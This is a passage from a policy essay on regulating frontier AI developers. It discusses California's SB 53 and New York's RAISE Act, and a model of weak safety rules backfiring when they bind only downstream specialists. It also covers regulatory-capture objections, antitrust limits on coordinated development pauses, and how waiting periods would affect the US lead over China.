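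A few states have passed laws governing frontier AI developers. Quartz reports that Amodei considers two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, early templates. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

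Neither law limits how fast companies develop models, and SB 53 largely lets each company decide how strict its framework will be. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its published promises, which can help it resist pressure to cut corners quietly but also gives it a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

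A federal law could override these state laws, so Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability would keep some pressure on companies to find dangers that lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

The prospects for a federal law improved in November, when Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. But Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

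### Weak rules for only part of the industry

A weak law can also backfire if it binds only the specialist that adapts a general-purpose model, not the model's creator. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, shows when this happens and which rules avoid it.

In the simplest version of their model, the creator brings the model to some level of safety and the specialist then adds more. Customers pay for the final level. Each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so two companies that each do half the work spend less in total than one that does it all. Suppose customers pay 2 for each unit of safety, the companies share this equally, and each company's cost is exactly the square of its contribution. We can then compare different rules:

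| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Creator must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the product's final safety is 1.0. A requirement of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though it already exceeded that level, because the creator knows the specialist will have to reach 0.9 anyway and so stops contributing. A requirement of 1.2 for the specialist alone raises safety but eliminates the specialist's profit.

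With suitable rules for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more. Each wanted the other to do more from the start, but neither could count on it. In a fuller version of the model, Laufer and colleagues also find cases where rules for both companies improve performance as well as safety.

The backfiring result holds only if the creator was already investing in safety voluntarily, because otherwise it has nothing to cut. Voluntary investment is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, but less plausible for protection against biological weapons, which few customers pay for. My example also fixes how the companies share revenue, whereas in the full model they bargain over it. Still, the result is a good argument against regulating only the insurers, hospitals and employers that use AI while leaving frontier developers to their own policies.

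### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic wants strict rules because it can afford to comply with them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to bring new accusations of this kind. Freedom Bunker reported that after the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

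Fixed costs are a serious concern for smaller developers. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The way governments write rules can add to the problem. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that, after a White House meeting with the industry's major companies, smaller AI developers were unhappy about a rulebook the government was keeping private.

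Amodei proposes exempting companies that are not near the frontier. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter requirements for smaller companies. California's law similarly places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions protect a start-up that builds an app, but they do less for a challenger that wants to build a frontier model, because the duties begin just as it becomes a real competitor. Public funding for the first audits, or a fee that rises with revenue, would reduce the burden on these challengers.

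The objection is weakest against the waiting period. A company that has just made a large advance must wait before using it to extend its lead, while companies further behind can use the time to catch up. This would be an odd way for Amodei to protect a leading position. Mandatory audits and paperwork are much better suited to that purpose, so legislators should judge each requirement separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole package because of who proposed it.

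Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can block a model could favour a political ally or punish a critic. Amodei wants the agency to follow clear procedures, and a right of appeal to a court would also help. But more procedure would make it harder for the agency to act quickly in an emergency.

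### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause would reduce what customers can buy. Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Legal uncertainty can discourage companies from cooperating even where a court would allow it.

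Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The engineers said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and left it to Congress to make exceptions. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

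The companies have legally safer ways to reach the same result. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did with its training run. They can share safety research without agreeing on release dates. They can also jointly ask for a law that imposes a waiting period, because American courts generally protect efforts to persuade the government, and a company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with anyone. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would have to be narrow, since companies that meet to discuss when to release models could easily go on to discuss prices.

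Antitrust law therefore makes a private agreement riskier but strengthens the case for legislation. It is a bigger obstacle to Pachocki's common limits than to Amodei's outline if those limits depend on an agreement between companies.

### Developers outside the agreement

An American law can't make a Chinese company wait. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a complete pause, but he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. How long that lead would last depends on how much waiting slows American developers.

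If American companies produced two new generations of models a year and stopped all research during each 60-to-90-day wait, they would lose four to six months a year. A lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone in one to three years, assuming Chinese developers advanced as fast as the Americans would without the waits. But the companies could continue research with their previous models. At the earlier estimate of 12 to 18 days lost per wait, the lead would last at least five years. The time lost rises as AI does more of the research, so the rule would slow companies most when its supporters consider it most necessary.

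Export controls could preserve more of the United States' lead by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Amodei supports three bills on this, and Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei thinks it has. However, controls meant to keep China behind may also make it less willing to join an agreement, because it would be accepting a slower pace while the United States worked to stay ahead.

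Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say directly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the obstacle is verification and diplomacy, but if he wouldn't, China isn't the main reason he opposes a pause.

The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. These could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but they don't limit what either country builds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, secrecy would be a greater problem than it is between American companies. Anthropic lets METR work inside the company, but neither government has offered the other's inspectors comparable access.
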